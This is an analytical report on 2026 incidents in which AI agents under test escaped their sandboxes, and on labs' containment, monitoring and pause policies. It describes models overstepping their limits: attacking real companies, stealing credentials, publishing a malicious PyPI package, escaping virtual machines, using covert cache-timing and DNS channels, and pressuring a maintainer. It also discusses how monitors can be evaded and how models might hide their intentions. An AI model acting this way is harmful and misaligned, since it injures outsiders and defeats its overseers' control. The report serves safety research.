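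In the tests that went wrong, Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, and Irregular built the network. Anthropic could have assumed that the network matched the prompt, and Irregular that Anthropic knew how the network was set up. This is a reconstruction, since neither company has published what it told the other. But Anthropic blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup and assumptions.

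Anthropic also seems to have known little about how some of the tests worked. In one, a document told the fictional company's employees to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI, and Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name. In September, Anthropic was still unsure whether publishing the package was the intended solution. A laboratory that doesn't know how a test is meant to be solved can't easily tell which connections the test needs.

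Meanwhile, in a company-wide security effort that began in April, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

### Four incidents, seven runs

The models got online by different routes and did different kinds of damage.

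The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that couldn't abort its impossible task. It got onto the internet and into a stranger's machine, where it used a password from a file to become an administrator. Anthropic says the model then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to access, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process.

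In a test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application, and its container had a direct internet connection. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the practice target before it searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. The model downloaded the users' email addresses, deleted an account and copied chat histories, and stopped only when the company's server no longer responded. It attacked the same company in three other runs. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found, because the model had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

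By about its 30th action, Mythos 5 had found credentials inside the exercise that gave it internet access. By about its 70th, it had settled on the PyPI plan, but it needed an account, which required an email address. Many email providers required a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It then found a free provider that PyPI hadn't blocked, and published the package more than 1,300 actions after choosing the plan. PyPI removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security vendors, which routinely run new packages to inspect them. That limited the harm, but the package was public, so anyone could have installed it. The session timed out while Mythos 5 was preparing another package.

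The fourth model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It could get online through the practice machines, which had their own internet access. After its target shut down, it scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets. It broke into one company's system using basic techniques, downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

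Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of these attacks at the time, so neither stopped them. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed either.

### Why the first search missed a case

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, identified three incidents by the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. To cover 141,006 runs that quickly, it used AI agents to search, and it looked at runs in which it believed Claude could have got online.

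That search missed a set of transcripts, including the January attack, from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review. The incidents happened because two companies were wrong about which tests were connected, and a search that starts from the same beliefs can repeat the error. The second search, of about 481 million transcripts, relied much less on such beliefs. It included training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and its first stage looked for traces of internet access, such as public network addresses. It found the same four incidents and nothing of similar or worse severity, which leaves open whether there were milder cases.

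Routine spot checks would probably have missed all the incidents. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns in. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including an incident. The open connection was far easier to find than its misuse because it was there whether or not a model used it.

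### One supplier, several laboratories

Irregular said in a reply published in mid-August that the incident with the real company's name involved "a few" of its customers, and that the disclosures after 30 July concern the same underlying issue. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the models involved included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

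The test simulated a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants data from a production database. Irregular normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but the check missed this little-known domain. Opus 4.7 later found accounts such as "ctf@example.com" in the real company's system. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had created them, possibly during its own other runs or another laboratory's.

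When different developers' models make the same mistake in the same test, the test is probably a large part of the cause. Irregular goes further, saying the incident shows nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour because the site was so poorly secured that most leading models could break in. Weak security explains why the attacks succeeded, but not why the models started them. Irregular says the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation.

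The two companies' accounts also differ on points that matter for responsibility. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Irregular's description fits the name clash, its main subject, but doesn't account for the PyPI attack or the practice machines with internet access. Irregular also says the model's instructions gave the target's internal addresses, while Anthropic says no prompt stated what was in scope. Both statements could be true, since giving a model the target's address doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere.

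### Anthropic's changing verdict

In July, Anthropic viewed the incidents as mainly an operational failure. By 31 August, it also blamed the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

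Anthropic's July verdict relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and the company now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims on that basis. July's main reassurance, that the research model had decided to stop, is also weaker now. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

The choice of verdict also had a political side. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic's handling of a leaked draft bill. Calvin said the company had written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and had later walked the letter back. Anthropic still reports no sign that the model had goals beyond the assigned task, so part of the letter's claim holds. But a model without such goals can still be dangerous if it will attack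 strangers to finish an exercise.

Closing the open connection is enough if that was the only fault, but if the models were also reckless, the same thing could happen through another gap or in a test that deliberately allows internet access. A case that AISI disclosed on 4 August supports the view that the models were also reckless. AISI had intentionally given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, so a connection left open by mistake can't explain the series of unauthorised actions that Anthropic says the model took on the live internet.

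Isolation seems to have been the inadequate layer in the four Irregular incidents, because the models used connections that were already open. The models' recklessness made the consequences worse and is a reason to expect harm from the next gap in isolation. But a developer can't retrain a model in the two or three days before a test, whereas either company could have checked the network.

So far, the September conclusion rests on Anthropic's own analysis. METR agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. It would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, whom Anthropic would allow to share confidential information. As of November 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published a result. It published a report that month on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its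 own development?* notes that this is separate from the hacking investigation.

An earlier METR review can't fill the gap either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal August report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR runs its own agent tests, so it had reason to check those too. In August, METR (2026) said an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

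### When realism justifies a live connection

Real attackers use the internet to look up targets, download tools and receive stolen data. Irregular argues that some tests lose their value without internet access. The concern is reasonable, because a test that underestimates a model's capabilities can lead a developer to release the model with weak safeguards.

That argument applies to some parts of a test more than others. In Irregular's malicious-employee scenario, the company was fictional and its database was on an internal network. Internet access might have helped a model look up documentation, but the model didn't need to reach other organisations' login pages. Stored web pages and imitation services could have provided much of the realism with far less risk, although they take time to build and a capable model may detect that they are fake.

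An October 2026 experiment by Trajectory Labs illustrates both the risk and that drawback. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of a BleepingComputer report, says the company told agents to obtain official answers to maths problems that didn't exist but supposedly belonged to FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The instructions repeatedly told the agents never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents probed Epoch AI's real website, looking for administrators' credentials and private evaluation logs.

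Epoch AI noticed the agents and set up a channel for them to message its staff, along with a test address. In three hours it recorded 36,411 requests to that address and 487 messages. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch, found the real server's address and went back to it. After the direct route was closed, they tried others. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't independently confirm this.

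The agents could recognise the copy, which supports Irregular's worry about unrealistic tests. But the copy failed to contain them because the network was still open. The experiment was meant to show how agents respond to an impossible task, and it's hard to see why that required access to another organisation's live website.

Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's July disclosure, called testing models' ability to attack "a spectacularly risky business". Outsiders bear much of that risk without having agreed to take part, so it seems fair to ask a tester who wants a live connection to show what the test would fail to measure without it and how quickly someone could stop a run that went out of scope.

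Anthropic now makes the second demand but not the first. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that leave the declared scope. It doesn't say how reliable that detection must be.

### What Anthropic now asks of evaluators

On 31 August, Anthropic published practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and it says it follows them internally too. By default, a hacking test should run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the model's access keys should stay outside the sandbox.

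Before a run, the evaluator should have the tested model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to escape. People should supervise this closely, and the model should stop and report if it gets out. The evaluator should also confirm that the exercise can be solved. Every prompt should state the scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that may be false. During the run, a monitor that has been given the scope should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and it should alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes outside that scope.

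These rules address most of what went wrong. For example, checking that the exercise can be solved might have caught the target that was set to shut down partway through a run. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it or the evaluator is responsible for the most important rule, verifying the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. It assigns the escape test and the solvability check to the evaluator, but doesn't say that the evaluator must send it the results. The same misunderstanding could therefore happen again.

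Time is another problem. Anthropic wants evaluators to test at length for escapes, using the model they are about to evaluate, so they can't complete this testing before they receive the model. An evaluator with 48 to 72 hours for the whole job will have to shorten either the escape testing or the evaluation. Laboratories that want this check done properly will have to allow more time for it.

Irregular's reply came out about two weeks before these rules, so it doesn't respond to them directly. Irregular says it disabled the affected test and reviewed the relevant logs. It is also expanding manual review and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans a white paper on safe testing, including standards for internet access.

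Tests built in-house need isolation checks too. When Anthropic reviewed its own recent evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

### Finding an open connection before the run

A simple network test would have exposed the problem, but only if someone ran it from the right places. A tester who checked only the agent's own container would have found Opus 4.7's direct connection but could have missed the others.

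| Check before the run | Connection it should have exposed |
|---|---|
| Try to reach an outside address from the agent's own container | The one Opus 4.7 used |
| Repeat the attempt from every practice machine that the agent can reach or take over | The one the research model and the early Opus 4.6 used |
| Repeat it with every credential available in the exercise | The one Mythos 5 used |
| Let a model try to get out, and record all traffic leaving the test network | Any of these, if the model finds it |

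The attempts should use several kinds of traffic, because a network that blocks web pages may still allow other connections. The results also need to be recent. Irregular now recommends checking fictional names again before each run, because test environments change and people keep registering new domains. Package names need the same check. Someone who looked up the missing Python package on PyPI would have seen that anyone could claim the name, and could have reserved it first.

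The builder is best placed to do the full set of checks, because it knows which machines and credentials it put in the exercise. But the laboratory decides to remove the model's safeguards, so it shouldn't rely on the builder's word. The laboratory can repeat the basic connection tests from inside the environment without knowing much about the design. Its harness can keep the model from starting until those tests pass, much as METR's platform does at its strict level.

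Most of these checks only find connections that somebody left open. They would have prevented the Irregular incidents, but they probably wouldn't have found the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in a package server. Only the escape attempt tests for such flaws, and it can miss one that the model finds later, over thousands of runs.

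## Does isolation still hold as models get better at hacking?

A developer who closes every connection left open can still lose control of an agent, because the sandbox is itself software that a good enough hacker might break. There is a general argument that a better sandbox can only postpone an escape. All substantial software has flaws, and models are getting better at finding them. On this argument, they will eventually find flaws faster than people fix them, and a model that keeps looking will then find one that lets it out.

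The conclusion holds only if the model tries to escape, the flaw leads to something worth protecting, and nobody notices and stops the model in time. This argument leaves out those conditions. Models also help defenders, not only attackers, so it isn't obvious which side will benefit more.

### Measured escapes

The security company Trail of Bits had early access to GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model with strong hacking skills. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how a company engineer told the model to break out of the kind of virtual machine the engineer normally used as a sandbox and read a file on the host. The model worked for hours with little help, and the engineer mainly restarted the host when it froze. After each success, the engineer made the setup harder to escape.

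| Setup | Result | Flaws the model used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine, host not fully updated | Host froze after about an hour | One disclosed a few weeks earlier |
| Same, with all the updates available for that version of Linux | Escape | Two already fixed by the software's authors, but not in that version of Linux |
| Same, with the virtual machine software rebuilt from the newest source | Escape | Three previously unknown, and one fixed but not in the installed kernel |
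| Firecracker, a microVM system designed for security | Host froze, no escape | Only flaws that the kernel's authors had already fixed |

Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the first attempt crashed the host before the model could read the file, so strictly the test produced two. The engineer had no doubt that the model would have got that attempt working with more time.

The security writer Bruce Schneier brought the test to a wider audience in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), where he concluded, "It won't work". That is fair for the ordinary virtual machine but too broad as a general claim, because Firecracker also runs virtual machines and the model didn't get out of it. Trail of Bits thinks the model might have escaped with more time.

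The conditions also favoured the model in some ways. It could download code and research papers, which an agent without internet access can't do. The engineer started it on the host and let it log in to the virtual machine from there, so it could study the host directly. This was one model on one machine, so we can't estimate an escape rate from it.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar exercise. Researchers told an early version of the model to escape from a secured sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandbox was supposed to allow access to only a few services, but the model got broad internet access and sent the message. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

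AISI helped build a more systematic test called SandboxEscapeBench, which puts a model in a container with a known kind of weakness and surrounds that container with a second sandbox. The tested models could find and exploit many of the planted weaknesses. The test measures how well a model uses an existing flaw, which is easier than finding a new one in software that experts have already checked.

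In all three tests, the researchers told the model to escape, so the results show what models can do when they try. Siren examined how often models try without being told, using much easier escapes. Developers need both figures because a model that can escape a virtual machine but almost never tries may be less dangerous than a weaker one that often tries.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

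Some people think a mathematical proof has already settled this question. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) includes a proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it will cause harm.

The proof starts by supposing that such a procedure exists. For any harmless program T, we can write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T finishes, so we could therefore use the procedure to determine whether any T finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so the procedure for detecting harm can't exist either.

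This doesn't show that a particular isolated machine must fail. The theorem is about predicting what a program will do, and isolation doesn't depend on prediction. A computer with no network connection keeps a program off the internet whether or not anyone can tell if the program is harmful. The theorem also covers all possible programs at once, so we may still be able to prove a specific program safe. A cautious checker could reject everything it can't prove safe, though it would reject many harmless programs too. The proof also relies on programs that can run forever, whereas a developer can stop every run after twelve hours.

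The theorem matters more for guardrails, because it means nobody can build a perfect automatic checker for arbitrary code. The miss rates of real classifiers are a more pressing reason not to expect one.

It is sensible to assume that the sandboxes developers use today contain usable flaws, but this isn't necessarily true of all software. Engineers have proved mathematically that the code of some small systems, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, does what its specification says. Such proofs assume that the hardware works as described, and most of the software around an agent is far too large to verify this way.

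### Can defenders fix flaws fast enough?

The Trail of Bits results are less discouraging on this point than they first appear, because the model's first two successes relied entirely on known flaws whose fixes hadn't reached the engineer's machine. Trail of Bits concludes that a version of Linux with rapid updates is now a requirement. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, where he says the company rebuilt its package server in early July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

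Updating quickly doesn't help against flaws that don't have a fix yet, and models are getting good at finding these even in software that many people have worked hard to secure. According to thezvi's *AI #190*, a group used ChatGPT in October 2026 to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser in six days and claimed a $250,000 bounty. People directed that work, so it doesn't show what an agent would do alone.

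The number of runs matters as well as the model's skill. Suppose each run has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping the sandbox. Over 20,000 runs, roughly the scale of OpenAI's testing in July, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 86%. Reducing that to 1% would require a sandbox that fails only about once in two million runs. The calculation assumes that agents in different runs can't share what they find.

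Some specialists think better sandboxes would solve most of the problem. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who said the day after OpenAI's disclosure that a freely available model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have done "this kind of sandbox escape" in most networks. The chief executive of Coder argues in TechRadar that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. They are probably right about OpenAI's first message board, which didn't depend on a software flaw. But nobody has shown that a 2025 model would have found the unknown flaws that the agents used later. An ordinary virtual machine with the newest software also failed against GPT 5.6-Cyber, so configuration can't be the whole explanation.

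In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) present their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They say AI safety researchers have largely treated the incidents as an alignment crisis and expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. The two communities' views are compatible. Better isolation would have stopped many of this year's incidents, but each new model requires stronger isolation than the last.

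### Getting out through a permitted channel

An agent doesn't always need a flaw in its sandbox to take actions nobody approved. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a hacking test, disclosed by AISI in August, in which AISI had deliberately given models internet access. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. These included an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project and a campaign to manipulate a project's maintainer into approving a change. The sandbox worked as designed throughout. In Bhushan's view, the problem was that the agents could do more than anyone meant to authorise.

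An agent can also use a permitted service to do what it can't do inside its sandbox. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to test a virtual machine product, the agent found that its sandbox couldn't run virtual machines, so it ran the tests on GitHub's servers. That was harmless and helpful, but an agent with worse intentions could run code outside its sandbox the same way.

Computer scientists have known about this kind of problem since at least 1973, when Butler Lampson asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how someone could let an untrusted program work on private data and be sure it passed nothing on. The program might leave a file where another program can read it, or hide information in the bill for its services. It might also use what Lampson called a covert channel, which was never meant for communication, for example by slowing the machine down in a pattern that another program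 can detect.

Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, which bars a program from calling any other program. If it does call one that isn't trustworthy, he argued, that program must be confined too. OpenAI broke this rule when it confined its agents but not the package server they used. Green notes that in September an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. DNS wasn't designed for conversations with chatbots, so this use is close to Lampson's covert channels.

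James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy applied this thinking to AI in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). They wanted researchers to study intelligent programs safely, and considered three threats from inside the container: leaked information, cyberattacks and the manipulation of people. Stronger isolation software does not prevent manipulation, as the approach to the maintainer in AISI's test illustrates.

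### Agents that influence one another

Green describes another threat, which doesn't require any agent to leave its sandbox. In a passage that Willison quotes, he combines two findings. OpenAI's alignment researchers found that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, planted instructions that tell an agent to spread them further. OpenAI's message board also showed that instructions in a shared package store can change what separately isolated agents do.

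Green calls these "the two halves of a worm", malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. If personal agents replaced OpenAI's test agents, and email, Slack and shared documents replaced the package store, a planted instruction could spread in the same way. It could spread even if every sandbox worked perfectly, because it would travel in text that the agents are supposed to read. Kapoor and Narayanan mention another such channel, an old wiki through which OpenAI's agents communicated despite restrictions.

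Green says nobody has yet seen such an injection in the wild, and one might die out, because a worm keeps spreading only if each infected agent infects at least one other on average. If a planted instruction works one time in 1,000, about the rate Anthropic gave for single attempts on Claude Opus 4.7, each infected agent would have to reach around 1,000 others, compared with 20 if it works one time in 20. Agents may also trust other agents more than strangers, as OpenAI's did when they joined the attack on Hugging Face, although those agents were all working on the same test and had their own reasons to cooperate.

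So developers have to consider what separate agents can all read and write. An unprivileged text file that many agents can edit may be more dangerous than a small flaw in one agent's container.

### Containment and detection

Verma (2026) raises a different objection in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, a December post for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit research group. The labs moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but Verma argues that our ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what models can do, and that we can't contain or control what we can't detect.

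The delays in known cases support her. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at Mitiga, says that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July and that nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one involving Gemini. Only the first figure clearly measures detection time, since the others may include time spent investigating or deciding whom to tell. Mitiga also sells security services. Even so, GPT 5.6-Cyber crashed a host within about an hour, so a monitor that takes weeks to detect an escape can't help stop it.

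Verma's claim seems right for software boundaries, which can fail at any time. A developer who can't detect an escape doesn't know whether the sandbox is working, and may read a lack of alerts as evidence that it is. Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong, because an unplugged computer contains an agent whether or not anyone is watching. Somebody still has to check that the computer is unplugged, and Anthropic's tests with Irregular went wrong because nobody made that check.

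Some warning signs, such as freezes and crashes, are easy to look for. Both the first attack on the ordinary virtual machine and the failed attack on Firecracker froze the host, and heavy use by agents crashed OpenAI's package server a week before the Hugging Face attack. An unexplained crash during a hacking test is a good reason to stop and investigate. However, a careful agent might avoid causing one. The Trail of Bits agent had permission to attack and no reason to avoid detection.

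### The replies and what they cost

The most direct response to models getting better at hacking is to give the agent less to attack and fewer places to go. Brooker (2026) recommends putting agents in a "box", an exact and deterministic layer outside the agent that limits which tools it can use and how. He thinks careful prompting and alignment help agents succeed but aren't enough to make them safe. Trail of Bits similarly recommends removing features the agent doesn't need, limiting how long it can run and starting each task in a clean environment.

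Tight isolation makes agents less useful, and not only by blocking package downloads. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the agent can read most of the user's files because a stricter rule would break many programming tools, and OpenAI accepts that the agent may therefore be able to read passwords. Commercial pressure also discourages tight limits. Anthropic says that not deploying agents means giving up more as they become able to do the work of a person or a whole team.

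**Physical separation** removes the path to the internet that a software flaw could open. It is inconvenient, because everything has to be brought in by hand, and expensive at scale. Training a leading model takes thousands of connected machines, so a laboratory would have to separate a whole cluster and give it its own packages, storage and staff. Agents inside could still attack one another or the cluster. Their work also has to come out eventually, and if someone runs an agent's code on an ordinary computer, any flaw hidden in the code comes out with it.

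**Using models to find flaws first.** Defenders have an advantage because they can give a model the full design of the sandbox, let it search for as long as they like and fix what it finds before a test begins. This is why several of the flaws in the Trail of Bits test now have fixes. But the developer has to pay for the search and for people to check and repair the results, and has to repeat the process whenever the software or the model changes. A new model may find flaws that every earlier model missed, so the search has to use the new model, as Anthropic now asks of its evaluators. The developer has to contain that model in the meantime.

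**Training the model to stop** is the only one of these replies that still helps once a model is outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on it in Codex because an agent can do harm even within the sandbox's limits, for instance by leaving behind code that later runs outside the sandbox.

It is hard to tell whether the training worked. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who helped invent a standard method of training models from human feedback, is doubtful. According to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and developers can't yet count on any of the available fixes. Siren suggests that newer models misuse an escape much less often, but a model that had only learned to hide its intentions might score similarly. Such a model would also be harder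 for a monitor to catch, so this kind of training could weaken detection while appearing to strengthen containment.

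## When do developers judge containment insufficient and stop?

A developer who can't tell whether a model has learned to respect its limits or only to hide its intentions still has to decide whether to keep training it. Some of the laboratories' rules for this decision apply when a model reaches a certain capability and others when an alarm goes off, while the newest require a written safety argument before a training run begins. OpenAI stopped work several times between July and September 2026, mostly in response to its models' actions rather than because a rule required it.

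### The Critical threshold and Astra

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to a model's capability level. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards that do this "during development, irrespective of deployment plans", so containment matters even for models that OpenAI never releases.

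OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

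OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a preliminary assessment, not a classification. OpenAI applied its strictest isolation rules anyway and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. Many Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August because they didn't yet meet the new standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* mentions that the company also encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training).

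OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. A model that can do this could plausibly break out of some sandboxes developers use for training.

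The framework doesn't give a number for when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, so OpenAI had to judge for itself. Part of its evidence came from simulated tests built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the tests around an incident it had already studied.

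A more basic weakness of the threshold was that the clause on safeguards during development didn't apply to the models that broke into Hugging Face in July. The first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level was Astra, which had no part in the breach. Either the threshold was too high to cover a dangerous model or, as some experts told Platformer, OpenAI's models had already crossed it.

OpenAI's clause specified a result, while Anthropic's required an argument and Google DeepMind's required an approved plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 policies, quotes Anthropic's requirement for an "affirmative case" identifying the risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. High-risk cases went to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the board. At Google DeepMind, a model that reached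 an "alert threshold" triggered a response plan, which internal councils had to review and approve. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its 2025 clause isn't a guide to its current commitments.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system for detecting when a particular run is going wrong, which a capability threshold can't do. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to analyze the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing suspicious activity.

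If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive". This means they should pause even if they are unsure, rather than wait for proof of a problem as they would with an ordinary alarm.

The rule might have changed the decision on 27 June to let the ExploitGym test continue, because the alert was true and the responders couldn't have shown otherwise. But the rule would have helped only if the system had given that alert the highest priority, and the alert came from a security tool that had detected only a search for other services.

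The two half-hours add up, so an agent could have about an hour between the first suspicious sign and a pause. A pause within that time could have interrupted much of the July attack, which took hours, but it would come too late to prevent harm that takes a single step, such as publishing the malicious package on PyPI.

OpenAI has since added faster controls. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. That time is counted only from when the order is given, so the human decision is still the slowest part of responding to any other kind of violation.

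Under guidelines OpenAI published in September, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This rule doesn't help if an engineer acknowledges an alert but misreads it. The 30-minute rule partly covers that case, but a team can still let the run continue if it wrongly decides the alert is false.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity adds roughly 20% to its computing cost, and every false alarm that takes more than half an hour to resolve pauses a training run. Developers therefore have an incentive to make their monitors less sensitive, and outsiders would find it hard to notice if they did.

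### What stopped, and what restarted

OpenAI's stops had different triggers and conditions.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Condition for restart | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a model built for long tasks | Failures that its existing tests had missed | New tests, alignment work and monitoring of whole sessions | Limited access restored by 20 July |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
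| Its largest planned training run | The same | Tests of safeguards and alignment in smaller runs | Restarted on 28 August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September | Repairs after attacks by its own agents, plus better monitoring and shutdown | Resumed on 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its authority in internal tests | None; OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further | Still held back in mid-November |

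The first row, from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), shows that a model can pass every test a developer has and still misbehave in use. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided one workload at a time which could resume.

OpenAI's restart of training on 28 August looks premature in hindsight. The company had said it designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload or service couldn't open a path to the internet by itself. Twenty-three days after the restart, a model in training exploited a configuration error and got out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model's environment was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI says it contained the incident.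 Even if nobody was harmed, the incident shows that the network was less closed than OpenAI believed when it restarted training.

During the pause that followed, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research environment. OpenAI had kept a few connections for performance measurements, logs and logins, and the agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services". Agents also escaped from virtual machines. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes how some agents communicated by manipulating a processor's cache (its small, fast memory) and timing how long data took to load. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973.

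OpenAI fixed what it found and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the tests had found no easy way for agents to get online and hide it from its monitors. Difficult routes, or routes the monitors would notice, could still exist, so OpenAI was relying partly on its monitors when it restarted and couldn't claim that the sandbox would contain agents by itself.

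OpenAI also now trains its frontier models on an "offline world" of stored web pages, with no access to the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training, which is a good reason to confine them more tightly than finished products. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that the benefits of disconnecting data centres would justify the burden for a company acting alone, since research teams would in effect have to move into them. OpenAI avoided some of that burden by copying web content in. It also wasn't acting entirely alone, since Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier.

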